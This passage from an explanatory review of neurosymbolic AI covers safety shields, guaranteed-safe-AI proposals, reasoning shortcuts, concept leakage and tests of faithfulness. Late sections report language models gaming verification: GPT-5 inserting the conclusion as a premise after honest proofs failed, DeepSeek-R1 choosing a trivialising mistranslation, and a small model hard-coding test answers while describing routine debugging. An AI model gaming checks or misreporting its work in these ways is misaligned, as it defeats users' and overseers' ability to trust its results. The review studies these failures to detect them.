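People can also use symbolic rules to stop a system from acting. Yang gives the example of a customer-service agent that must state a refund's amount as a separate symbol before paying it, so that a rule or an employee can check the amount. A program that does such checks automatically, called a shield, compares each proposed action with a formal rule and then allows, changes or rejects it. A shield enforces the rule on every new action, unlike a training penalty such as semantic loss. Marra and colleagues note that a shield can also work during training, to keep a robot from learning by dangerous trial and error.

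The household agent of Albinhassan and colleagues has a strict form of this protection. At each point in a plan, a program lists the actions the record allows and stops the language model from writing anything that doesn't continue one of them. For example, the model can't write a step that takes the apple out of the fridge until an earlier step has opened the fridge. Every finished plan is therefore possible under the program's rules.

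This proof shows that a plan obeys the rules, but the plan can still fail at its task, such as heating the potato. With only the restriction in place and no search for a good plan, the largest model succeeded in 32.3% of the tasks in the harder simulator. Compliance would guarantee success only if the rules included everything people want from the system.

The guarantee also holds in the simulator only if the rules describe it correctly and the record refers to the right objects. Otherwise, a solver can approve plans that cannot work, as the robot planner's solver in *NSDL* did with 109 plans. The same limit would apply to a shield on a car. Suppose an engineer proves that the car never drives on while the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but the parser misses one pedestrian in a thousand. The proof is correct, but the car will still fail to stop for about that share of pedestrians. Proving the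 rule about actual pedestrians would require defining a pedestrian in pixels, which nobody can do.

Parsing errors also add up when a rule combines many symbols, as they did in the long sums. Skirzyński and colleagues describe a program that tests 27 conditions to check a completed Sudoku grid. If the parser misjudges each condition 1% of the time, independently of the others, the program will reject about 24% of valid grids.

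A shield can use probabilities to allow for uncertainty, for instance by stopping the car whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.01. Marra and colleagues note that the guarantees may then be only probabilistic, and that looking further ahead can make the calculation much harder. Where full certification is infeasible, they suggest bounding the probability of a violation, certifying single components, or limiting guarantees to stated operating conditions. The car will still drive on if a pedestrian is wearing an unusual costume and the parser puts the probability of a pedestrian at only 0.001.

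### Proposals for much more capable AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of far more powerful systems on similar principles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report a working system. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this agenda through its Safeguarded AI programme.

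Its main difficulty is the same as the car's, on a larger scale. A proof about a world model protects people only if the model includes the ways they could be harmed. That may be achievable for a power grid, whose engineers already have good models. It is much harder for a system that talks to people, since no one has a reliable mathematical model of what a conversation will lead somebody to do. Marra and colleagues point to recent systems that combine language models with proof checkers. These could make verification easier, but the world model could still be inaccurate.

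Bengio, Cohen and colleagues instead propose, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would answer questions with probabilities that take all the plausible theories into account. The system could also estimate the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

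An exact calculation over so many theories is infeasible, so neural networks would have to approximate it, as they do in A-NeSI. A person could read the question and the resulting probability of harm, but could not verify the inference that connects them. Another objection is that people could turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying it out.

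## Can a system be right while its symbols mean the wrong thing?

The shielded car example assumed that the parser recognises pedestrians but occasionally misses one. The parser can also learn the wrong meaning for a symbol and still make the car stop every time it should. Suppose it outputs red_light whenever the camera shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs the pedestrian symbol. The traffic rule makes the car stop for either, so every action is correct. But when the car stops for a woman on a crossing, the trace gives a red light as the reason.

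This is a reasoning shortcut. More training on the same kind of data won't remove it, because the network learns only from pictures and the correct actions, and it already gets every action right.

### When another rule reuses the symbols

The table compares the intended parser with two faulty ones. One gives the same name to red lights and pedestrians, and the other swaps their names.

| In the picture | Intended symbols | Single name | Swapped names | Action |
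|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | none | none | go |
| red light | red_light | red_light | pedestrian | stop |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | red_light | red_light | stop |
| both | both | red_light | both | stop |

Marconato and colleagues imagine putting such a parser into an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. Either faulty parser labels a lone pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on. The parser that swaps the two names would also make the ambulance wait at a red light on an empty street. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) likewise places the harm in later tasks that reuse the symbols, because every rule holds during training.

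Further training can spread the fault. If developers later teach the car to stop at stop signs, the network may learn to label them with the red-light symbol, which already has the wrong meaning. And if the parser never reports a pedestrian, the proof about the shielded car covers no real pedestrians.

Some shortcuts do no harm as long as the task stays the same. In one simulated game, an agent must fetch a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. An agent that swaps their names plays just as well, and the confusion matters only when a new task treats the two differently. Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts are not a problem for someone who wants only accurate answers that obey the rules, but shortcuts do affect anyone who reads the symbols or uses them elsewhere.

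### How more sums can fix the digits

In arithmetic, whether a shortcut exists can depend on a few extra examples. Suppose a system learns to read digits from only two sums, in which images of a 4 and a 5 make 9 and images of a 3 and a 2 make 5. It could misread the images of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

Two more sums rule this out. If two images of a 5 make 10, the network has to read each as 5. It must then read the image of a 4 as 4 to make 9. If a 3 and a 5 make 8, it must read the 3 as 3, which in turn fixes how it reads the 2.

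If the training data contains all pairs of digits, the same argument works for every digit, because no two pairs of equal digits have the same sum. Ordinary digit addition therefore has no shortcuts, as long as the same network processes each image separately. A network that processes both images together could still output the digits in reverse order.

Even without shortcuts, accurate sums are weaker evidence of accurate digits than one might expect. For sums of two digits, the proven upper limit on the share of misread digits shrinks with the square root of the share of wrong sums, so cutting wrong sums by a factor of 100 lowers that limit only by a factor of 10.

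The rule also affects which symbols are easy to learn. If the answer is the larger of two digits, an answer of 0 means both digits are 0, but only 1 in 100 random pairs gives that answer, while 19 in 100 give an answer of 9. Marconato and colleagues therefore expect a system trained on random digits to recognise a 9 more easily than a 0.

### Counting the wrong readings

To count shortcuts, one can ignore the pixels and look only at how the parser renames what is really there. Let g be the true features of a scene, α(g) the symbols that the parser reports for it, and β the answer that the rules give for a set of symbols. A remapping α fits the training data if

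β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data.

The intended remapping leaves every g unchanged, and any other remapping that fits the training data is a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues prove that if several combinations of symbols give the same training answer, even unlimited error-free data and correct rules may not determine what the symbols mean. The proof assumes a network flexible enough to learn any mapping from inputs to symbols.

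The driving rule is simple enough that we can count its shortcuts by hand. Suppose the data include all four combinations of red light and pedestrian. The car can go only when there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, so the parser has to report that combination correctly. The other three all make the car stop, so the parser can report any of the three for each of them. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 256 possible remappings keep every answer right. One of the 27 is the intended one, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

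The general theorem comes from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023):

number of shortcuts = number of remappings that fit − 1.

If every combination occurs in the data and the network can learn any remapping, an answer shared by M combinations multiplies the number of remappings that fit by M^M. For the driving rule, the factors are 1¹ for going and 3³ for stopping, so 27 remappings fit. Excluding the correct one again leaves 26. Adding a green_light symbol that the rule does not mention gives two combinations for going and six for stopping, which raises the number that fit from 27 to 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624.

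Most of these remappings require a network that uses the whole scene to set each symbol. Suppose instead that red_light can depend only on whether a red light is present, and pedestrian only on whether a pedestrian is present. Both symbols must be off on an empty road. The pedestrian symbol is therefore also off when there is only a red light, so red_light must be on to stop the car. The same applies to a lone pedestrian, so only the intended mapping is possible. If each symbol depends on one feature but training determines which, the two names can also be swapped.

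Reading each image separately doesn't always rule out wrong symbols. In the earlier task of deciding whether two images show different digits, each a 0 or a 1, 2² × 2² = 16 remappings give the right answers. Reading each image separately with the same network leaves only the correct reading and the swap of 0 and 1 that van Krieken and colleagues observed.

Larger tasks need software such as countrss, which turns the conditions into a logical formula and estimates the number of solutions before training. It assumes that the parser handles each object separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows that finding the exact count is #P-complete, like computing the sums in probabilistic inference. Even deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, about as hard as proving that a difficult puzzle has no solution. Checking that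 no two values can swap places isn't enough, because three or more could still rotate among themselves.

In DeepProbLog and similar systems, a count of zero possible shortcuts guarantees that a network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the intended symbols, as long as the input reveals the true features and these determine the answer. A positive count shows only that a network could learn a shortcut, and experiments are needed to find out whether networks do so in practice.

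### Correct answers beside wrong symbols

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks and measures for such experiments that also includes countrss. They concluded that getting good symbols was "a far-from-solved problem" for both ordinary networks and neurosymbolic ones.

The later study *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) scored both answers and symbols. DeepProbLog received the correct rules, while a concept bottleneck model also had to learn the final step from symbols to answers. Neither received labels for the symbols. The F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system misses cases or reports false ones. The last column shows how well the learned final step worked on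 the true symbols.

| Task | DeepProbLog: answers | DeepProbLog: symbols | Bottleneck model: answers | Bottleneck model: symbols | Bottleneck model: final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Scenes of simple solids | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Street scenes (BDD-OIA) | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

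Digit addition serves as a check because it has no shortcuts, and both systems learned the digits. The result is completely different when the task is only to say whether the sum is odd, because a system can answer correctly by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, without telling a 3 from a 7. DeepProbLog's answers were almost perfect on both tasks, so a user could not have told from them that its digits were reliable only for addition.

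The street scenes in BDD-OIA are the most realistic test but the hardest to interpret. They are real driving images with labels for four actions and 21 features, such as pedestrians and red lights. Many of the answers were wrong too, so some of the wrong symbols must be ordinary misreadings. DeepProbLog also scored 0.88 on a measure of how far a system merges distinct features, where 0 means no merging. The bottleneck model scored 0.06, yet its symbols were about equally poor, so a system can have poor symbols without merging features.

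### When the system learns the rules too

If a system also learns its rules, a mistake in the rules can compensate for a mistake in the symbols. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. In their example, the task is again to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, but the training pairs never have an even digit first and an odd one second. The system reads odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, and learns to subtract the second symbol from the first. Two odd or two even digits give 0, and an odd digit followed by an even one gives 1, so every training answer is right. The pairs missing from training, an even digit followed by an odd one, give −1, which isn't a possible answer.

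Such combinations can far outnumber ordinary shortcuts. For the same task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones. They don't count consistent renaming as a fault. If a system swapped the names of red lights and pedestrians and its learned rules used the new names correctly, a person could rename both afterwards. But if the system had merged red lights and pedestrians into one symbol, renaming it couldn't separate them.

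They also trained a bottleneck model on the incomplete set of pairs and tested it on the missing kind. Its answers scored 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on the new kind. Labeling every digit in training raised the score on the new kind only to 0.40, because the final step could still be wrong. When the researchers also trained the final step on the true digits, the score rose to 0.97. But when they tested that step separately on the new kind of pair, it averaged only 0.69, and results varied widely between runs.

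Training methods that need no labels helped little. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to treat altered copies of an image alike and different images differently, made the model merge fewer digits. It did not make the digits or the rules more accurate.

### Labels, extra rules and extra tasks

When the rules are given, a designer can reduce the number of shortcuts by changing the rules, the training data, the training objective or the kind of network. Labelling the symbols is the most direct method, but it is expensive, and a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations and still misname the others. Marconato and colleagues suggest starting with distinctions that matter for safety, such as pedestrians and red lights. The type of obstacle on the road may matter less.

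Changing the rules requires no labels. For example, a designer could add a rule that red_light and green_light are never both true. A parser that marks pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever somebody crosses in front of a green light, unless it also misreported the green light. This works only if the data include such scenes and the designer knows which rule to add. In digit addition, the designer cannot add a rule without changing what addition means.

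A network can also satisfy an extra rule without learning anything from it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of shortcut. The rule about red and green lights holds if the network never reports either light. Faronius and Dos Martires saw this behavior when no training example broke their rule.

Training on several tasks that use the same symbols has an effect like adding rules. In the example with two sums, suppose the system must also say whether the first digit is greater than the second. For the image of a 3 followed by the image of a 2, the answer is yes, so the system can no longer read the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. But it could still read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6, which satisfies both tasks.

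Marconato and colleagues recommend products instead and write that the sum and the product together leave only the intended reading. But for the two pairs in their example, the order of the digits affects neither the sum nor the product, so the system could still swap 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. Adding the comparison to the sum and the product would rule this out. This oversight shows how hard it is to tell by inspection whether a set of tasks is sufficient, which is a good reason to use a program such as countrss. Each extra task also needs its own labelled answers.

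### One labelled example per symbol

Prototype methods need only a few labelled examples of each symbol. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) uses one per symbol. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space. The symbol's prototype is the centre of the points for the labelled image and slightly altered copies of it. The probability that a new image shows that symbol is proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the image's distance from the prototype.

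During training, the system uses a list prepared in advance to find combinations that give the correct answer. It then adjusts the network towards the combinations that the prototypes make most probable. For two images of digits that add up to 10, there are nine possible pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. The prototypes give the highest probability to the pair that looks most like the images.

Whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku grid is valid depends only on which cells hold the same digit. Renaming the four digits in any of the 24 possible ways leaves every answer unchanged, so a system can't learn the intended names from grids marked "valid" or "invalid", however many it is given. Adding even one label per digit therefore makes a big difference.

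The table shows the percentage of correct symbols and answers on Sudoku grids and on sums of two digits. In the sums, each training pair had two even digits or two odd digits, and each test pair had one of each.

| Method | Sums: digits | Sums: answers | Sudoku: digits | Sudoku: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without prototypes | 27 | 5 | 32 | 76 |
| Older prototype method | 85 | 74 | 99 | 91 |
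| New prototype method | 96 | 93 | 99 | 90 |

Without prototypes, the system classified about three quarters of the Sudoku grids correctly while misreading most of the digits. On the sums, the same weakness led to wrong answers on unfamiliar pairs. The new method was about as accurate as the older one on Sudoku and took half as long to train.

The list of candidates matters at least as much as the prototypes, which Galván-López and colleagues call the primary mechanism. In their Sudoku results, removing the prototypes lowered digit accuracy from 99% to 90%, whereas keeping only one candidate combination lowered it to 73%. They have not yet tried the method on street scenes, where a cyclist or a person half hidden by a van may look very different from the single labelled pedestrian.

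### Changing the network

Another remedy, suggested by the count for the driving rule, is to build the network so that each symbol depends only on its own feature. This is easy for digits, because each image holds one digit. For a street scene, a person or a trained detector first has to draw boxes that separate the traffic lights from the pedestrians. A detector that can find the traffic lights already has much of the grounding the system was supposed to learn.

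A designer can also train the network to reconstruct its input from the symbols. This discourages the network from giving two different digits the same symbol, because it couldn't then redraw both, but it doesn't prevent the network from swapping their symbols. Reconstruction is also impractical for a street scene, which contains far more detail than a few symbols can describe.

None of these remedies works everywhere. In the results that Marconato and colleagues collected, symbol labels and older prototype methods removed all shortcuts from the digit tasks and from two kinds of puzzles with geometric shapes. None of the four remedies that researchers had tried on BDD-OIA, including these two, removed all the shortcuts there.

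### Showing the ambiguity

A system can at least express any ambiguity that remains. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes an ideal parser as one that spreads its probability evenly over the readings that fit the data equally well. For a scene in which the car must stop, it would give a third each to a red light alone, a pedestrian alone and both together. The red light and the pedestrian would then each have a probability of 2/3, and the car would still be certain to stop.

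As with the swapped digits, a parser that treats the symbols as independent can't represent this uncertainty. It would give an empty road a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which would lower the probability of stopping to 8/9, and training would penalise that.

BEARS and neurosymbolic diffusion models both come closer to the ideal. BEARS averages the predictions of several models. In the driving task, that average would be unsure about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights, on which the models agree. Five to ten models are enough in practice, although training them takes more computing power than training one.

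People can use this uncertainty to decide which symbols to distrust and where labels would help most, though it does not correct any symbol. In experiments with BEARS, requesting labels where the models' uncertainty was highest reduced the number of labels needed. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Do pretrained parsers escape the problem?

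The experiments so far mostly concern networks that learn their symbols from the answers. A large pretrained model has already learned a meaning for "pedestrian" from huge numbers of captioned pictures. Marconato and colleagues expect such training to work like a mixture of labelling the symbols and training on many tasks at once, since a model probably has to distinguish basic colours and shapes to match pictures with captions.

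The mechanism behind reasoning shortcuts is largely absent when developers use such a model unchanged. GPT-4, which parsed the text for BIP-ALM, was not trained on whether that system's final answers were right. It can still misread a sentence, but training did not reward it for errors that kept those answers correct, such as calling a cupcake a wine glass.

The pressure returns if developers fine-tune the parser on answers, and it could return if they try many prompts and keep the most accurate one. In the driving task, a prompt that led the model to describe pedestrians as red lights would score as well as a correct one.

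Pretraining doesn't guarantee good symbols either. Marconato and colleagues cite studies in which pretrained models failed to identify some basic visual features, and Stein and colleagues found that models that write both the symbols and the program can produce wrong symbols that still lead to the right answer. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models translate written rules into logic. They gave the models a complete list of symbols with their meanings, noting that widely used open-weight models can have trouble identifying symbols in data. Some of the resulting formulas were still wrong, and the errors could have little effect on the final predictions, so high accuracy can hide faulty rules as well as faulty symbols. To find out what a pretrained parser's "pedestrian" symbol stands for, a developer still needs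 pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians, including some crossing where there is no red light.

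## Can information reach the answer without showing in the symbols?

Suppose a developer has made that check, and the pedestrian symbol appears exactly when there is a pedestrian. The trace can still be incomplete because of leakage, which occurs when a symbol's value carries information that its name does not express. Koh and colleagues called their design a bottleneck because the answer depends on the input only through the named features. The final stage receives those features as numbers, but a person inspecting the model mostly reads their names.

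### A lamp in the second decimal

The kitchen alarm shows how leakage works. Suppose a developer replaces the Bayesian calculation with a small network and trains it together with the parser on past nights when glass broke, each labeled with whether the alarm should have sounded. If the hall lamp was on, someone in the family was up and had dropped a glass, so the alarm should have stayed silent. The system has no symbol for the lamp, but it can still get every answer right if the parser encodes whether the lamp was on in the decimals of window_open.

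| Window | Hall lamp | Value of window_open | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | off | 0.63 | yes |
| open | on | 0.61 | no |
| closed | off | 0.13 | no |
| closed | on | 0.11 | no |

The final network only has to sound the alarm when the value is above 0.62. The symbol is accurate, since its value is above 0.5 exactly when the window is open. A person comparing the first two nights would see almost the same confidence that the window was open, and no reason why the alarm sounded on only one of them.

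The original inference layer could not have used this code. That layer gives a burglar a probability of 0.64 if the window is open and 0.02 if it is closed. Weighting these by the parser's values gives 0.41 with the lamp off and 0.40 with it on. A parser trained through fixed rules could still change the answer by reporting an open window as closed whenever the lamp is on, but then the symbol would be wrong, and checking the parser against labelled pictures would reveal the error.

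### Two demonstrations from 2021

Leakage can occur even when the parser and the network that uses its symbols are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a parser to report whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only images of other digits, so the correct value of both symbols was always "no". They then trained another network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the parser's two probabilities. It should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time.

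The parser had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so it was never rewarded for passing on extra information. Its probabilities still carried some because they reflect how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". For instance, a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher probability.

Joint training makes the effect much stronger. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis from the same kind of knee x-rays as Koh and colleagues, but let each model use only one of the ten features. Models given the true value of that feature had typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Jointly trained models, which had to predict the feature from the x-ray, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Joint training with all ten features reached 0.42, so removing nine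 of them increased the error only slightly. A single number labelled "bone spurs" must therefore have carried a good deal of information about the rest of the knee.

### Measuring what the names leave out

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a reported value reveals about the correct answer with what the true value would reveal. For symbol i,

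leakageᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) / H(y) − I(cᵢ; y) / H(y)),

where y is the correct answer, cᵢ the true value of the symbol and ĉᵢ the value the parser passes on. H(y) is the entropy of the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the four kinds of night in the table are equally common, the true state of the window removes 38% of the uncertainty about the alarm. The reported value removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A related score measures how much more the reported symbols reveal about each other than the true ones do.

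Accuracy can miss leakage completely. On pictures of simple solids, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that got every symbol and every answer right and differed only in how much weight training gave to the symbols. When the researchers replaced the reported symbol values with the true ones, one model did as well as a final stage trained on true values, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. That model's final stage had learned to use the decimals in the reported values. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

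Developers increasingly use pretrained models instead of people to label the features. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects leakage in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*. They ranked the features by how closely their true values track the answer, starting with the least related. They trained simple classifiers on the first feature, the first two, and so on, once with the true values and once with the model's. Their leakage score is how much better the classifiers did on average with the model's values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tasks were to spot a red pill-shaped object, to classify celebrities as male or female from 39 facial attributes, and to identify birds. The table gives F1 scores for the answers.

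| Source of the training labels | Shapes: answers | Shapes: leakage | Faces: answers | Faces: leakage | Birds: answers | Birds: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, with a newly trained parser | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
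| CLIP, used directly | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

On faces, the model with LLaVA's labels answered as well as the one with human labels but leaked far more. On birds, all the models with machine labels leaked less. Low leakage is not always a good sign. On shapes, the model with Grounding DINO's labels leaked very little, but its symbols carried almost no information about the object, so its answers were close to guesses. The labelling models were small even for 2025, and stronger ones might do better.

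A model can also get a good leakage score by ignoring its symbols. The score of Parisini and colleagues measures what the symbols contain, not whether the answer depends on them. When Skirzyński and colleagues applied it to four designs, three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth had the best score, 0.002, but it predicts its answer from the image instead of from its symbols.

### Yes or no instead of a number

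The obvious remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no", which researchers call hard symbols. This would remove the information about the lamp, because 0.61 and 0.63 both become "open". How much accuracy is lost depends on how much of the task the named features cover. In one experiment in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the task was to name an object's shape from symbols for other properties of the scene, which say little about shape. An ordinary bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time. Two versions that calculate the answer from yes-or-no decisions were right 24.2% of the time, roughly the accuracy that the symbols alone could support. On bird photographs, where the attributes are more informative, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 75.5% in one version and 73.5% in the other.

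Hard symbols also discard genuine uncertainty, such as the 0.45 for "tomato" in the salad example. The dilemma is most serious when the final stage is a trained network, because it can treat 0.45 either as a probability or as a code for other information, while a fixed probability rule can only treat it as a probability.

A compromise is to draw "yes" or "no" at random with the parser's probability, compute an answer, and average over many draws. The final stage then never receives the decimals. In the kitchen, switching on the lamp could change the probability of an alarm by at most 2 percentage points, the difference between 0.63 and 0.61. This works only if the final stage receives one draw at a time, since otherwise it could recover the decimals by counting the "yes" draws.

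Training can also penalise leakage while keeping the numbers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a component that predicts each number from the true symbol alone, and penalises the parser for whatever the component can't predict. On the shape task, the strictest setting removed all measurable information about unnamed features, and accuracy fell to 24.9%. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a better trade-off. Its techniques cut leakage by up to 97% without lowering accuracy when added to one existing method, and by 46% to 74% with a loss of about 2% in accuracy when added to another.

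Even hard symbols can leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no symbols captured more about the digit images than one might expect, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that irrelevant hard symbols can leak too. Ten yes-or-no symbols can form 1,024 patterns, more than enough to carry information about a lamp. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by construction, but in their version the final stage learns only from the true symbol values, so it can't learn from patterns in the parser's output.

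Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage. He argues that the real problem is an incomplete list of features, and that with such a list, the symbols cannot fully explain a model's predictions even if nothing leaks. This last claim seems doubtful, because the 24% model's answers follow from its symbols, although most of the answers are wrong. His proposal is more persuasive as a way to keep models correctable. It trains a model to answer well when somebody has set all the symbols to their true values, and allows any leakage compatible with that.

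### When the parser has already read the question

A language model that writes rules or priors can put far more information into them than two decimals can hold, and it has often read the question first. In the system of Wong and colleagues, the language model translates the question before it writes the background knowledge and the program. If it already favours an answer, it could choose assumptions that lead to it.

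In the original kitchen example, a prior of 0.1 for a burglar gave a posterior of 0.64. If a language model's initial guess was the cat, it might write a prior of 0.01, which gives 0.14. If its initial guess was a burglar, it might write 0.5, which gives 0.94. The symbols, likelihoods and formula are the same in all three traces, and a reader might accept any of the priors. But if the model chose the prior to suit its guess, the posterior only restates that guess.

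A similar problem arises in logic. Suppose the premises are that every student has a library card and that Bob has one. It doesn't follow that Bob is a student. A language model can make it follow by reversing the rule or by adding "Bob is a student" as a premise, and a proof checker will accept either proof. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate 303 logic problems into the language of Lean, a proof checker, and decide whether each conclusion was true, false or uncertain.

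In one set-up, each model wrote the translation and the proof together. The researchers told it to prove the conclusion in one run and the opposite in another. A faithful translation of consistent premises allows at most one of these proofs. On the larger set of 203 problems, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and the instructions, but most of these had faulty premises or labels. After excluding the faulty problems, 0 to 4 remained. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even when a hint suggested that a literal translation might not be enough.

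The results were worse when the models first wrote a translation and then had to prove the conclusion from it without changing the translation. Over three runs of every problem, GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 attempts. Of the 105 additions the researchers analysed, 59 stated the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after an honest proof had failed. DeepSeek-R1 added a premise only once, but it made mistakes in the translation itself. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that one reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", and it chose that reading. GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly, then added the conclusion as a premise, but still reported the answer as uncertain.

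Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's additions but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, because the faulty translation is the same in both stages. Kim and colleagues had another language model classify the suspicious cases, but it missed some errors, including one where "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores. The true rate of unfaithful translation may therefore be higher than they found.

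A formal translation can also improve an answer without producing it. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared three ways of classifying legal cases: a language model alone, a language model reasoning over a formal version of the case, and a language model that translates the case for a solver. The second was the most accurate, but it misread parts of the formal version and relied on unstated assumptions instead of carrying out the logic. Even with a solver, the language model may put the result into words, and *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) points out that the answer a user receives can differ from the solver's verdict. A developer can avoid this mismatch by displaying the verdict directly.

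In ordinary code, a model can write the answer directly into the program. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a small model, Gemma 3 4B, trained to write programs that pass a set of visible tests. It often wrote a table of the expected answers instead of code that computes them, so the programs passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones. Its written reasoning often described only routine debugging. Anyone who reads the program can spot such a table, but a slanted prior is harder to spot because it looks like any other assumption.

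All of these studies concern logic or ordinary code. Experiments by Wong and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about probabilistic programs. Their language model's programs usually matched people's judgements better than its direct answers did, so the programs cannot simply have repeated those answers. This holds only on average, and the priors for any single problem could still have reflected a guess at the answer.

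### Testing whether the symbols decide the answer

The most direct precaution is to hide the question from the parser. For the kitchen alarm, a language model could set the prior before it learns anything about the night. This is harder when the model writes a new program for each problem, because the question determines which variables matter. A developer could still reveal the topic, such as the strength of the athletes, but hold back the match results until the priors are fixed. An ordinary program should then reject any later change to the priors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 added to the translation even though it was instructed to leave it alone.

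Another option is to check the translation against an independent one. *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives formulas from each sentence with a fixed linguistic analysis, and a solver tests whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to them. This could catch the reversed rule about library cards before anyone relies on the proof, but it could not check a prior of 0.1 for a burglar, because no sentence in the input gives a prior.

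A developer can also change one symbol, such as the state of the kitchen window, and check whether the answer changes as the rules require. If the answer hardly changes when it should, something other than the symbol is determining it. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. Parisini and colleagues note that poor performance after correcting a bottleneck model's symbols is a sure sign of leakage, but good performance doesn't rule leakage out.

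The reverse test is better at finding leakage. It changes something in the picture that the symbols don't describe, such as the lamp, and leaves everything they do describe the same. If the alarm changes, the trace is incomplete. However, the tester has to guess what might be leaking. Rounding every value to "yes" or "no" avoids this guess. If accuracy then drops a lot, the decimals mattered, although part of the drop may come from losing information about uncertainty rather than from stopping leakage.

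Kim and colleagues' method of asking for proofs of opposite answers also applies to probabilistic programs. A tester could ask for one program that estimates the probability that a canoe team wins and another that estimates the probability that it loses. If the estimates are 0.64 and 0.55, they add up to 1.19 rather than 1, so the two programs must rest on different assumptions. Language models also vary from run to run, so the tester would need to compare this discrepancy with the differences between programs written for the same question. The test would miss a bias that favours the same team in both programs.

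## What does the structure do to accuracy, and where does it break?

In most published comparisons, pipelines are more accurate than single networks. The size of the advantage depends on when the comparison was made, because the networks keep improving, and on what counts as success, because a pipeline can reach a right answer from symbols that do not match the input.

### Gains that depend on the benchmark

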